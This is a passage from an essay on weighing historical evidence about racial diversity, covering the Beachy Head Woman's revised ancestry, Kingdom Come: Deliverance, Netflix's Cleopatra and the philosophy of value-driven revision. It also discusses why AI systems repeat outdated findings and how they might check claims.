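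Redfern and Hefner (2021), in *Bioarchaeological evidence for Black women in 14th-century London*, add that diplomacy, pilgrimage and war brought people from North Africa and the Middle East. There are also individual cases. In 1259 Henry III ordered the arrest of Bartholomew, a runaway "Ethiopian" slave whose master had brought him to England. Hadrian, the abbot who helped organise the church at Canterbury in the late seventh century, came from North Africa, though nobody knows what he looked like.

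Literary sources need more care. The chronicler Richard of Devizes put Moors on a list of people to avoid in London in the 1190s, but the list comes from a satirical speech. Chaucer describes an apprentice in the *Cook's Tale* as "broun as a berye". Redfern and colleagues favour reading him as a black servant whom scholars have overlooked, but Chaucer uses almost the same phrase for the Monk's horse. The apprentice may have been meant as an African or only as a man with a dark complexion, so the line is too ambiguous to count as evidence of who lived in London.

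These records show that people of African descent sometimes lived in medieval England. No surviving source gives their share of the population, in London or elsewhere in the country.

### *Kingdom Come: Deliverance*

The best-known popular dispute over medieval diversity is about *Kingdom Come: Deliverance*, a video game released in 2018 by the Czech company Warhorse Studios. The game is set in 1403 in a few square miles of countryside south-east of Prague, and Warhorse advertised its historical accuracy. Almost everyone in it is white, apart from some Cumans, a people from the Eurasian steppe who fight in the Hungarian army.

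Critics objected years before the release, including the blog *MedievalPOC*, which collects images of people of colour in European art. Daniel Vávra, the game's director, replied on Twitter that there had been no black people in medieval Bohemia, and added "Period." When the game came out, Robert Purchese's review for Eurogamer quoted a historian, Sean Miller, who pointed to African visitors in Constantinople, black Moors in Spain and black people in large German cities. Miller argued that nobody could rule out that such a traveller had fallen ill in Bohemia and stayed.

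Vávra had good reason to think that a few Bohemian villages in 1403 had no black inhabitants. But his tweet made the same claim about a whole kingdom over several centuries, including Prague, which had been the seat of an emperor, and no search of the records could prove it. Some of the game's defenders treated its villages as representative of medieval Europe in general. That is plainly wrong for Muslim Spain, and for Portugal after the 1440s, when ships began to bring in enslaved West Africans in large numbers.

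His critics also drew too strong a conclusion, in the opposite direction. Evidence from Constantinople and Spain shows that medieval Europe had black inhabitants, but it is weak evidence about a Bohemian village hundreds of miles away. The thirteenth-century statue of St Maurice in Magdeburg Cathedral shows that a German sculptor could carve a convincing African face, and perhaps that he had seen one, but it doesn't show how many Africans lived in Magdeburg, let alone near Prague. Miller's traveller was possible, but that doesn't make it an error to leave him out. If one person in a thousand in the district had been black, which is probably far too high, a game with 300 characters drawn at random would still have had no black characters about 74 per cent of the time.

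The sequel, released in 2025, moves to the rich silver-mining city of Kuttenberg and its surroundings, and includes Musa, a learned traveller from Mali. This time the complaints came from people who accused Warhorse of giving in to political pressure. Musa is invented, and a visitor from Mali would have been extraordinary in Bohemia, but the game presents him that way and explains how he got there. Including him doesn't imply that Africans were common in Bohemia, just as the villages in the first game don't imply that there were none in Europe.

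## Replacing an overturned finding: the Beachy Head Woman

Researchers will revise some of the findings above, and an AI system may keep repeating the old versions. The Beachy Head Woman, a Roman-period skeleton from Sussex, is a good case study because specialists gave three different accounts of her ancestry between 2013 and 2025. The first two reached the public with more certainty than the specialists had expressed.

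### The skull and the plaque

In 2012 the Eastbourne Ancestors Project, which re-examined old skeletons in the council's collection, found her skeleton in a box in the basement of Eastbourne Town Hall. The label gave the place as Beachy Head, a headland outside the town, and the year as 1959. Nobody has found a record of an excavation. Radiocarbon dating put her death between AD 129 and 311, and her bones indicated a woman of about 18 to 25.

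*Beachy Head Woman*, a December 2025 paper by Walton, Marsh and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the tests. In 2013, specialists at the University of Dundee examined her skull by eye and found its features "consistent with" sub-Saharan African ancestry. They stressed that such judgements are difficult because skulls vary so much within and between populations. For the model of her face, they chose mid-toned skin and dark, wavy hair because these occur in sub-Saharan Africa but are also common elsewhere. Isotopes in her teeth fitted a childhood on the south coast of Britain, although parts of the continent have similar values.

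An accurate short answer in 2014 would have been, "She lived in Roman Sussex and probably grew up on the south coast. She may have had sub-Saharan African ancestry, judging by her skull, but skull shape is a rough guide and there is no DNA result yet."

The evidence supported no stronger word than "may". If one person in 500 in rural Sussex had African ancestry, and the test had the invented error rates used earlier for skulls (80 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms), a skull classed as African would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of belonging to someone with that ancestry.

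The public versions made much firmer claims. Archaeology's *England’s “Beachy Head Lady” Was Sub-Saharan Roman* (2014) described her as "a young woman from sub-Saharan Africa", presenting a possible ancestry as her place of origin. It also reported that she had lived in south-east England.

In 2016 the historian David Olusoga called the Beachy Head Woman "the first black Briton known to us" in his book *Black and British*, and she appeared in his BBC series of the same name. The BBC also put up a plaque at the cricket pavilion in East Dean, a nearby village. Cyprus Mail's *How did a woman believed to be from Cyprus end up in* (2023) gives its wording, which included "Of African origin, she lived in East Sussex 2nd-3rd century AD", without a qualifier such as "possibly".

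The book and the plaque added no evidence, so the right answer in 2016 was the same as in 2014. A plaque, museum label or television programme deserves only as much weight as the research behind it. In this case the research was one examination of a skull, and no scientific journal had published the findings.

### The Cyprus result

In 2017 researchers at the Natural History Museum in London sequenced some of her DNA. They recovered too little for a scientific paper, but it suggested that she lacked recent sub-Saharan ancestry and was more likely to come from the eastern Mediterranean. Because her teeth were consistent with a childhood in England, they proposed that she might have been born in Cyprus and moved to Eastbourne when very young.

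The result reached the public anyway. In 2022 Jo Seaman, the archaeologist who had led the early research, wrote in a note added to an online article that DNA analysis "has since concluded" that the woman's ancestry was southern European, "most likely Cyprus". Google Arts & Culture's *Beachy Head Lady* also said that it "has now been determined" that she was very likely from Cyprus. It credited the work to the Crick Institute, as several newspapers did, but the research paper attributes it to the Natural History Museum.

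An unpublished result is hard to weigh because outsiders can't see how much data it depends on. But telling a West African from a European takes far less DNA than telling a Briton from a Cypriot, so the 2017 data gave a fairly good reason to doubt the woman's African origin and a poor reason to accept a Cypriot one.

A good answer in 2022 would have been: "Based on her skull, researchers once thought she might have had African ancestry. An unpublished DNA test reportedly points to southern Europe instead, perhaps Cyprus, but nobody outside the team can check it yet. She seems to have grown up on the south coast of England."

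*'Absurd': BBC plaque for 'first black Briton' removed* (Bishop, 2023) reported in October 2023 that residents of East Dean had complained about the plaque and the parish council had voted to take it down. The councillors were right to remove it, even though the story that replaced it in the headlines, that the woman was from Cyprus, was also wrong.

### The 2025 study

In 2024 the museum's team returned to the DNA it had extracted seven years earlier. Only about 13 per cent of the DNA read in the first round of sequencing was human, and most of the rest came from microbes. The team now used a capture method, in which short probes bind to human DNA at positions known to vary between people and pull it out of the mixture. This gave at least five separate reads at more than 80 per cent of roughly 1.2 million positions, while the York genomes from 2016 averaged about one read per position. Contamination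 with modern DNA was between 1 and 3 per cent.

Walton and colleagues compared the Beachy Head Woman's genome with those of more than 20,000 ancient and modern people, including 96 from rural Roman Britain whose genomes had only recently become available. She was genetically closer to people in Great Britain than to any other living people, and she resembled rural communities of her own time in Britain and northern Europe.

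They tested directly for African ancestry with a measure called the *f*4 statistic. At each position, the calculation uses the frequency of one genetic variant in four groups. In outline it is:

*f*4 = average of (woman − Iron Age English) × (African population − chimpanzee)

If the woman and the Iron Age English descend from the same population with no African admixture, the two differences are unrelated and the average is near zero. Recent African ancestry would make her resemble the African population at many positions, moving the average away from zero. Her results closely matched those of other people from Roman Britain. The York man with Middle Eastern ancestry had a visibly different result, so the test could detect his non-local ancestry.

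The DNA also gave a 91 per cent probability of blue eyes and a 96 per cent probability of light hair. The most likely skin colour category was "intermediate", at 71 per cent, with about 20 per cent for the two paler categories together and 9 per cent for the two darker ones.

Some uncertainty remains. The link to Beachy Head depends on a box label. The isotopes still allow a childhood in parts of the continent, and a single African ancestor many generations back could have left no trace. Her carbon isotopes were unusual for the group, perhaps because she ate more plants of the type that includes millet. None of this is a reason to return to the African or Cypriot account. Pontus Skoglund, a geneticist who was not involved, told Guy in *Story of ‘first Black Briton’ rewritten by advances in ancient DNA technology* that the analysis was "straightforward and robust".

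A system can now answer: "She was very probably a local woman. A DNA study published in December 2025 found that her ancestry was like that of other people in Roman-era southern Britain. Earlier suggestions that she was African or Cypriot came from her skull and from a DNA test with too little data."

This answer can be firmer than the earlier ones because the journal had the paper reviewed, the team put its sequence data in a public archive, and the paper reports even the tests whose conclusions the team has abandoned.

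Articles about the correction also contained mistakes. Guy writes that the DNA revealed she was "born in southern England", but DNA can't show where anyone was born. The Independent's *Mystery identity of Beachy Head skeleton finally revealed* attributes the claim that she had African origins to an earlier DNA test, but that claim was based on her skull. Even the museum's article, Ashworth's *The changing story of the Beachy Head Woman*, describes her skin as "light", which is not the category the paper reports.

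### Two bad readings of the correction

The Spectator Australia's *Why did scientists think the Beachy Head Lady was African?* (2025) reports that people who had suspected the scientists of an agenda now felt vindicated. Other evidence still supports the view that Roman Britain was diverse. She was one of several hundred people whom researchers have tested, and inscriptions provide evidence that never depended on her. The same article mentions a tombstone on Hadrian's Wall for a freed slave called Victor the Moor, and a unit of Moors stationed there. In the University of Reading's *Roman-era 'Beachy Head Woman' originated from southern UK* (2025), Hella Eckardt, who co-wrote the new study, also pointed to the inscriptions.

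Walton and colleagues conclude that other cases based on skulls, or on older DNA work that nobody could authenticate, may also need reassessment. Eckardt's own project used skull measurements for York's Ivory Bangle Lady, so this advice applies to that project too. The Spectator Australia overlooks this when it says the York woman "has been confidently identified" as North African. One failure doesn't show how often skull-based identifications are wrong, but it is a good reason to stop calling them confident.

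The opposite mistake is to describe the whole episode as science correcting itself and ignore how people promoted the claim. That description is fair to the scientists. The Dundee report was cautious, and Seaman and Caroline Wilkinson, who worked on the skull and the face, are co-authors of the paper that overturned the old account. Thomas Booth, a bioarchaeologist at the Crick, told Guy that the original researchers "did the best they could".

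The people who spread the claim did less well. Walton and colleagues list books, newspaper articles, academic works and teaching materials that repeated it, including a teachers' pack that a London council commissioned in 2023, after Seaman's note. Some writers drew further conclusions from it, such as Face2Face Africa (2018), which cited her and the Ivory Bangle Lady as evidence that sub-Saharan Africans travelled widely through trade and lived better than many locals. They may have acted in good faith, and Olusoga had Seaman's support at the time. Still, if a user asks whether the BBC got this wrong, an AI system should say yes, because the plaque stated as fact what the skull report had offered as a possibility.

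### Why a language model may repeat the old claim

A model whose training text ends in mid-2025 will have been trained on the African and Cypriot accounts of the Beachy Head Woman, but not on the result that replaced them, which was published later.

A later cut-off helps less than one might expect because the old pages stay online. In September 2026, *Archaeology* still had its uncorrected 2014 item on its website, although the magazine had also published *New Thoughts on England's Beachy Head Woman*. The claim had nine years to spread through books and lesson plans before Seaman's note, much longer than the new paper has had. A question containing "first black Briton" may also steer a model towards the older texts, where that phrase appears.

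Most research on outdated knowledge in models concerns medicine, where doctors' advice changes and the date of each change is on record. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) assembled 16,501 questions from medical reviews, including 512 whose answers had changed. All eight models tested had memorised outdated answers, and the researchers traced some of this knowledge to the training data.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on what a guideline had recommended in a given earlier year was only 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on current guidelines. Although this seems to contradict the result above, the two are compatible if models often fail to keep track of which answer belongs to which date. Such a model could give one user the old answer, that the Beachy Head Woman was African, and give the 2025 result to another who asks what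 people believed in 2016.

AI systems can invent answers as well as repeat outdated ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six small open models on 3,511 items each. It counted between 18 and 190 cases of "stale recall" per model, with the most in the model whose training ended earliest, in September 2022. "Confabulation", or inventing an answer, was more common in every model. These models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the counts are a poor guide to current products. But a wrong answer about a little-known skeleton could easily be one that never appeared on any website.

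### What search adds

Search is the obvious remedy for a question like this because it gives a model access to papers newer than its training text. But the search may return an outdated page, or the model may not use the right page when the search returns it. *HoH* (2025) is a benchmark that measures how outdated documents affect answers, and *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies why models leave available evidence unused. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) covers subjects that change quickly. How often search would correct an answer about an archaeological find is still unknown.

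The Beachy Head Woman would be a fair test. In August 2025, three years after the Cypriot account became public, a local website's page, *Beachy Head Woman*, still said that forensic and isotope analysis had shown her to be of African descent. School History's *Beachy Head Lady Worksheets* reports the Cypriot result but still concludes that people from beyond Rome's North African frontier were present in England, a conclusion that had depended on her being African. It also describes the labels from the 1950s and then, in its list of common questions, says the skeleton emerged from an eroding cliff in 1953.

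A system that chose the account found on the most pages could easily choose the African one. Choosing the newest page would be better but not safe, because a new worksheet can copy an old one. The newest account can also be wrong, as it was in 2022, when it was the Cypriot one.

### Checking a named find

An AI system with search can check a claim about a particular skeleton or object in six steps.

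1. Search under every name the find has had. Many popular pages call her the Beachy Head Lady, while the 2025 paper calls her the Beachy Head Woman.
2. Look for the latest scientific study of the find itself and read at least the abstract. Note whether it has passed peer review.
3. Write down which method supports each claim and what that method can show. In this case, DNA supports the claim about her ancestry and isotopes support the one about her childhood.
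4. Trace the other pages back to the studies they rely on. Dates can mislead here, since Walton and colleagues published online in 2025 but the journal's volume is dated 2026, and a careless count would make two studies of one.
5. Compare the wording of news reports with the abstract, especially words such as "born", "black", "light" and "proved".
6. If the study overturns an earlier claim, drop whatever depended on that claim as well. Mention the old version briefly if the user has probably heard it.

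The steps are the same when a find that once seemed local turns out to be foreign.

They also change the answer to a more general question. When asked who the first black Briton was, a system should no longer name the Beachy Head Woman or replace her with the next candidate. It could reply: "Nobody knows. The Beachy Head Woman used to have that title, but DNA has shown that her ancestry was local. People from Africa did live in Roman Britain, though the records rarely describe their appearance. The clearest early DNA evidence of recent sub-Saharan ancestry comes from two people buried in Kent and Dorset in the seventh century."

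A system without search can't run these checks, but it can still consider the method behind a claim. A model trained only on texts from 2016 could have answered with "may" because the claim depended on the shape of one skull, even though the later DNA results weren't available.

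## Telling revision led by evidence from revision led by values

Specialists changed their account of the Beachy Head Woman because they had better DNA evidence. People who saw an agenda behind the earlier account were alleging revision led by values. Both kinds happen, and an AI system needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't depend on the user's preferences or its own biases.

### Tucker's distinction

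In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker observes that all historians who do research are revisionists in a sense, since otherwise they could only repeat what their teachers told them. He describes three ordinary reasons for revising. Historians may find new evidence, or a new source of it, as they did when they discovered the value of archives in the early nineteenth century. They may change their minds about what is significant, as some did when present-day terrorism led them to study the anarchist bombers of around 1900 again. Or they may judge the same events by different moral or artistic standards.

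Tucker calls a change of judgement "value-driven revision" and considers it legitimate. The name is easy to confuse with "norm-driven revision", which changes the description of what happened. A historian who comes to think that the Roman conquest of Britain was a crime has only changed her evaluation. She moves into norm-driven revision if she then raises her estimate of the number killed because she thinks a crime ought to have more victims.

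Tucker's main example of illegitimate "revisionist" history is Holocaust denial, whose defenders hold to it whatever new evidence appears. He explains it by distinguishing two kinds of values. *Cognitive values*, such as precision, consistency and diligence in looking for evidence, help historians choose the account most likely to be true. People guided by *therapeutic values* judge an account by how it makes its audience feel, for instance by whether it relieves guilt or raises self-respect. Tucker has no objection to a true account that also comforts people, such as an African American who may gain confidence from learning about the ancient cultures of Africa, but he objects when people treat the comfort as a reason to believe the account.

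In nineteenth-century Bohemia, nationalists treasured some supposedly medieval Czech poems. Tomáš Masaryk, who led the national movement and later became the first president of Czechoslovakia, helped expose them as forgeries, although they were useful to his cause.

The National Endowment for the Humanities' *All History Is Revisionist History* claims that historical revision has produced as many wins for conservative arguments as for liberal ones.

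### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Most people can't re-examine a skeleton, so they rely on agreement among specialists. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), Tucker argues that agreement among historians indicates knowledge if the group is large, varied and free from coercion. Historians who accept that the Holocaust happened include Jews and Gentiles, Germans and Britons, and people on the left and the right. Shared knowledge explains their agreement, since no single bias would. Deniers, by Tucker's account, are all Nazis or Nazi sympathisers, so a shared bias easily explains why they agree.

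Invented figures show why each condition matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a historian who studies it has an 80 per cent chance of endorsing it if it is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. One endorsement makes the odds 2 to 1 in the claim's favour, a probability of 67 per cent. If five historians endorse it independently, each doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. If the other four follow the first, the five endorsements count as one and the probability stays at 67 per cent. If all five would lose their jobs for disagreeing, they would endorse the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

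In *Historiographic Opinion*, a later chapter of the book, Tucker argues that when historians in such a varied group disagree, the best explanation is that they have opinions rather than knowledge.

Variety is a weaker safeguard than he suggests, because people of different nationalities and politics can still share an assumption. Many archaeologists came to prefer a small Anglo-Saxon migration partly because they distrusted earlier nationalist archaeology, and DNA evidence later counted against that view. So it is worth checking what an agreement is based on as well as who shares it.

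### How much evidence is enough

Few philosophers object when values guide a scholar's choice of question. One historian may study African migrants because she cares about racism, and another may study Iron Age farmers because his family has always farmed. Philosophers disagree about whether values may also affect the answer.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science*, gives the example of a new treatment. If a disease is deadly and has no treatment, doctors can reasonably act on weaker evidence than they would want for a mild disease they can already treat.

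The trade-off can be put in a line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the cost of stating it if it is false, and *M* the cost of withholding it if it is true. Stating it has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

In the invented cemetery used earlier to show how skull tests overcount rare groups, a skeleton flagged as African had a 14 per cent chance of having African ancestry. If a false plaque is nine times as bad as a missing one, a council should put one up only when the chance is above 90 per cent. If overlooking a real case is nine times as bad as wasting a DNA test, a chance above 10 per cent justifies the test. So this skeleton should get a test but not a plaque.

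The probability is still 14 per cent in both decisions. Douglas says that values play an *indirect role* when they help to set the threshold. They would play a *direct role* if somebody raised the 14 per cent itself because they wanted the skeleton to be African, or lowered it because they didn't. She accepts a direct role for values in choosing projects and ruling out cruel methods, but says that a direct role in judging what the evidence shows would amount to wishful thinking.

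The two kinds of revision are harder to tell apart when researchers are still describing their data. Douglas describes toxicologists who disagreed about some of the same rat liver slides when judging whether the pollutant dioxin had caused cancer. Anthropologists who score skulls by eye must settle similar doubtful cases before they calculate anything.

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, because they can state a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that scientists must still decide whether the evidence for that probability is good enough. Isaac Levi also disagreed with Rudner, holding that scientists should apply the same rules of inference whatever the social consequences.

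Jeffrey's advice suits an AI system best, though Rudner is right that it doesn't entirely remove the problem. The system's users disagree about which mistake is worse. Some worry most about writing black people out of British history, and others about museums inventing them. Douglas herself says we should not rely on experts if we disagree with how they weigh the two errors. A system that serves both groups can tell them how strong the evidence is without choosing between them. If it demanded 90 per cent certainty for one side's claims and 60 per cent for the other's, it would be practising *asymmetric hedging*, which means hedging claims that favour one political side more than equally supported claims that favour the other.

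### The objection that all history is value-laden

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate evidence from values in this way. Kuukkanen describes in *Philosophy of History and Historiography* how Hayden White's *Metahistory* (1973) turned philosophers' attention to the literary form of historical writing. Tucker quotes White's view that historical narratives are "verbal fictions, the contents of which are as much invented as found".

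Feminist critics of science made a more practical objection from the 1980s. They showed that careful, honest researchers had reached sexist conclusions about primates and human evolution because nobody had questioned their assumptions or proposed an alternative. The old picture of Roman migrants as soldiers and officials may have lasted for a similar reason.

One reply comes from *Philosophy of History*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Kuukkanen's has replaced. It holds that willingness to test one's ideas against uncomfortable facts is also a value, and that many historians have acted on it. Choosing a subject makes historical knowledge incomplete but not false. A historian of trade and a historian of religion would write very different books about Roman London, and both could be accurate.

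Tucker replies that White's view does not explain why historians agree. If they chose between accounts on political or artistic grounds, they should be as divided as artists, yet historians with opposed politics agree about a great deal. *Our Knowledge of the Past*, a largely favourable review of Tucker's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that he separates knowledge from interpretation too sharply.

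That criticism is fair for words like "cosmopolitan". The York man's Middle Eastern ancestry is a finding, and a historian's politics give no reason to doubt it. Whether Roman York was cosmopolitan depends partly on how many such people a city needs to count as cosmopolitan, and no measurement can settle that. In the older encyclopedia entry's example, historians can work from the same facts about the Industrial Revolution and still dispute whether "revolution" is the right word. Values affect the words historians choose, the subjects they emphasise and the assumptions they forget to check. An AI system can deal with much of this by stating the finding before it uses a word like "cosmopolitan" to describe it.

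### Five tests

These questions help to show whether evidence supports a revision. They apply equally to claims of more diversity and claims of less.

1. *Is there new evidence or a new method?* If an account changed after a new excavation or DNA study, evidence may well explain the change. If only the public mood changed, the account needs a closer look. It could still be right, because scholars sometimes notice an old mistake without finding anything new.
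2. *Would the same evidence persuade if it pointed the other way?* Imagine the same method and the same number of skeletons supporting the opposite conclusion. Anyone who would then call the evidence flimsy should call it flimsy now.
3. *Do independent methods agree?* Tucker (2025), in *Historiographic Reasoning*, bases detailed knowledge of the past on several independent pieces of evidence that fit together. DNA and isotopes go wrong for different reasons, so they are unlikely to mislead in the same way.
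4. *Does the claim outrun the data?* A common case is a claim about what was typical that depends only on evidence of presence.
5. *Do specialists who dislike the conclusion accept it?* Bias is a poor explanation for accepting an unwelcome result. The correction about the Beachy Head Woman passes this test, since two of the original researchers co-wrote it.

The last test requires knowing what the specialist really thought. Tucker discusses a book in which David Abraham argued that German big business had backed the rise of the Nazis, and which Henry Ashby Turner condemned for misusing evidence. Turner was a leading opponent of Abraham's thesis and not a Marxist, but Tucker presents him as a fellow Marxist who agreed with it, which would make him an ideal reluctant witness. Abraham's book did contain serious errors, but Turner's criticism was not a concession against his own side.

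The philosopher Kevin Elliott has questioned how clear the distinction between direct and indirect roles is. He and others point out that scientists' reasoning is often hidden, sometimes even from themselves. Douglas answers that we can look at patterns of argument, particularly whether a scholar's claims change with new evidence. None of the five tests requires knowing anyone's hidden motives.

### Motives and abuse

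A scholar's motive can't refute a finding, because the DNA in a tooth is the same whatever result the scholar hoped for. The motive matters most when we have to take the scholar's word, since people who want a result are more likely to see it where it isn't. It matters much less once other researchers can examine the data.

The German historian Ernst Nolte treated Nazism partly as a response to Bolshevism. Tucker thinks this shifted blame away from Germans and the causal argument was weak. But he distinguishes Nolte from Holocaust deniers, because Nolte accepted the evidence that the Holocaust happened. Nolte's opponents therefore had to answer his interpretation with arguments, which they did.

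An accusation that a museum changed its findings for political reasons is also a claim about the past, so it needs evidence. Tucker points out that conspiracy theories usually show that a group gained from an outcome, but not what the group did to bring it about. A museum may well want a more diverse audience, but that doesn't show that anybody there altered a result.

Abuse of a scholar doesn't confirm her claims either. The insults Mary Beard received in 2017 are no evidence about how many Africans lived in Roman Britain. But scholars who see a colleague abused may keep their own views quiet, which makes agreement among the rest a less reliable guide. The same is true if scholars keep quiet for fear that colleagues will call them racists.

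### Four claims compared

| | West African ancestry in seventh-century England | Racism and plague deaths in London | Local descent in Roman Britain | Medieval Bohemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least two people there had recent West African ancestry | Structural racism made black Londoners likelier to die of plague | Most people descended from the Iron Age population | No black people lived there |
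| Political direction | More diversity | More diversity | Less diversity | Less diversity |
| New evidence or method? | Yes, ancient DNA | Partly: more skulls, but an error-prone method | Yes, ancient DNA | None offered |
| Persuasive if reversed? | Yes; DNA of this kind also identifies people as local | No; the same skull method couldn't prove London all white | Yes; the same studies also found foreigners | No; patchy records can't rule out any small group |
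| Independent methods agree? | Partly: two cemeteries, but only DNA | Not yet; no DNA from these skeletons | Partly: isotopes at Colchester fit | None tried |
| Outruns the data? | No | Yes | No, though the early cremated dead are missing | Yes |
| Reluctant specialists accept it? | Too early to say | Doubtful | Probably; the dispute is about the size of the minority | Doubtful; a historian objected publicly |

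The claims about West African ancestry in England and local descent in Roman Britain are well supported, though people on opposite political sides tend to quote them. Stronger versions, such as "seventh-century England was multiracial" or "Roman Britain was homogeneous", would not be.

The plague claim has far more research behind it than the tweet about Bohemia, so treating them as equally bad would be unfair. But every step in its argument is uncertain, from the skull evidence to the conclusion that racism was the cause. DiGangi and Bethard share the plague team's concern about racism, so their criticism of judging ancestry from skulls by eye is unlikely to come from hostility to the conclusion.

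### Gauging agreement when nobody has held a survey

Historians seldom poll one another, so an AI system usually has to infer what they agree on from what they publish. The phrase "most historians agree" is not enough, and the historian David Hackett Fischer warned against using it as proof (quoted on the blog Vridar, 2017). He cited a writer who admitted that nobody had extensively studied drug use in early industrial England, then declared that every historian of the period "knows" working mothers commonly dosed their babies with laudanum. Fischer knew of no empirical evidence that established this.

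Recent handbooks and review articles are a good place to start. If they state a claim without arguing for it, their authors probably expect colleagues to accept it. The claims that critics don't dispute are also informative. For example, James Gerrard questioned whether the genomes in the 2026 preprint represent Roman Britain as a whole. He was disputing how common foreign ancestry was, not whether it was present.

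Counting papers can overstate agreement. Rebecca Redfern is an author of all three studies of African ancestry in plague-era London described earlier, so they are closer to one opinion than to three. A statement by a university department, such as the Cambridge classicists' in 2017, likewise shows what one group thinks. Agreement between geneticists and archaeologists who worked in several countries with different material would be much stronger evidence.

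Knowing who writes about a subject also helps. Vridar's *Justifiable Appeal to Consensus, Take 2* (2025) describes research by Michael Alter, who collected data on who wrote English-language texts about Jesus' resurrection over the past 500 years. If believers are much more likely than others to write such books, counting the writers who accept the resurrection mostly measures who chose to write. A system can make a similar but rougher check by looking at writers' disciplines, countries and institutions.

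Sometimes the experts are too few, too alike or under too much pressure for their agreement to mean much. According to a passage from Tucker's book quoted in Vridar's *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025), outsiders have to follow the scholars' reasoning instead. In that case an AI system should describe the evidence rather than say "historians agree".

### Cleopatra on Netflix

Netflix released *Queen Cleopatra*, a documentary series with acted scenes, on 10 May 2023. The black British actress Adele James played the queen. The Egyptian government called the portrayal a "blatant historical fallacy". According to the German broadcaster DW, a lawyer asked prosecutors to block Netflix, and the former antiquities minister Zahi Hawass said, "Cleopatra was Greek, which means she was fair-skinned, not Black."

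Cleopatra ruled Egypt from 51 to 30 BC. Her dynasty, the Ptolemies, descended from one of Alexander the Great's Macedonian generals and often married within the family, so most of her known ancestors were Macedonian Greeks. But nobody is certain who her mother was, although many historians think she was another member of the dynasty, and her father's mother is unknown. If that grandmother was Egyptian, Cleopatra would have been a quarter Egyptian, or half if her parents were full siblings. Even then her colouring would be uncertain, because Egyptians varied in appearance. Her body has never been found, so there is no DNA to test.

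The Netflix series did not follow any new evidence about Cleopatra's ancestry. Netflix instead described the casting as "a nod to the centuries-long conversation about the ruler's race", as quoted by GDN Online. The best-known physical evidence for African ancestry in her family was a skull from Ephesus, in modern Turkey, that some researchers attributed to her sister Arsinoe. In 2025 a team led by Gerhard Weber of the University of Vienna reported that the skull belonged to a boy aged about 11 to 14.

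The case for a black Cleopatra therefore depends mostly on the gaps in her family tree. Her unknown grandmother could equally have been Syrian or Jewish, but few people would accept a documentary that presented Cleopatra as either on that basis.

The government's case for a pale Cleopatra has a similar weakness. Mostafa Waziri, head of Egypt's Supreme Council of Antiquities, said that statues and coins showed her light skin, but a coin can't show skin colour. Her features are also open to interpretation. Her lips are "delicate" in the translation of his statement in MEMRI's *Netflix Series Cleopatra Draws Fire In Egypt For Distorting Egyptian History* and "fluffy" in NDTV's *Egypt Slams Netflix For Depicting Cleopatra As Black Woman In New Drama-Documentary*.

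Cleopatra's family tree and portraits both fit Greek descent, but they are only partly independent evidence, because a Ptolemaic queen had good reason to have artists make her look like a Ptolemy. As far as her ancestors are known, the evidence supports saying that she was mostly of Macedonian Greek descent, but not that she "was black" or "had white skin."

Expert opinion needs care here too. The New Arab's *Egypt tells Netflix 'Cleopatra was light-skinned' ahead of show release* reports that the antiquities ministry published statements from experts who, it said, all agreed. Their agreement adds little, because the ministry had chosen them, the government had already taken a side, and a member of parliament was calling for a ban on Netflix. A better reason to accept Cleopatra's Greek descent is that historians in other countries, who had much less at stake, had long described the Ptolemies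 as Macedonian Greeks.

Both sides had motives unrelated to Cleopatra's ancestry. Jada Pinkett Smith, the executive producer, said that she wanted her daughter and her community to know the stories of black queens. The Egyptian comedian Bassem Youssef complained that Hollywood "has been erasing my people", as Misbar's *Netflix's Series "Queen Cleopatra" Ignites Outrage for "Blatant Historical Fallacy"* (2023) reports. One can sympathise with either side and still ask for evidence about Cleopatra's ancestry.

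On this evidence, the casting was led by values. Waziri's best argument was that Netflix had presented the series as a documentary, since viewers are more likely to take an actor's face in a documentary as a claim about how the person looked. Tina Gharavi, who directed the series, argued that Cleopatra was more likely to have looked like James than like Elizabeth Taylor, who played her in 1963. Gharavi was right to apply the same standard to Taylor, but nobody has the evidence to say which resemblance is more likely.

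If a user asks whether Cleopatra was black, an AI system could reply: "Probably not, in the sense most people mean today. She came from a Macedonian Greek dynasty, and most of her known ancestors were Greek. Nobody knows for certain who her mother or one of her grandmothers was, so she may have had some Egyptian ancestry. We have no reliable evidence of her skin colour."

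## Writing the answer

The US government and the leading AI companies have written rules that affect how a system should answer questions such as whether Cleopatra was black. The rules call for accuracy and openness about uncertainty but leave most decisions about wording to the developer or the model.

### What the written rules require

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two conditions for the language models that US agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes putting historical accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

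The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04, 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies have had to include both conditions in new contracts for language models since 11 December 2025, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. Neither document governs what companies offer the public, though a company may well use the same model for government and public customers.

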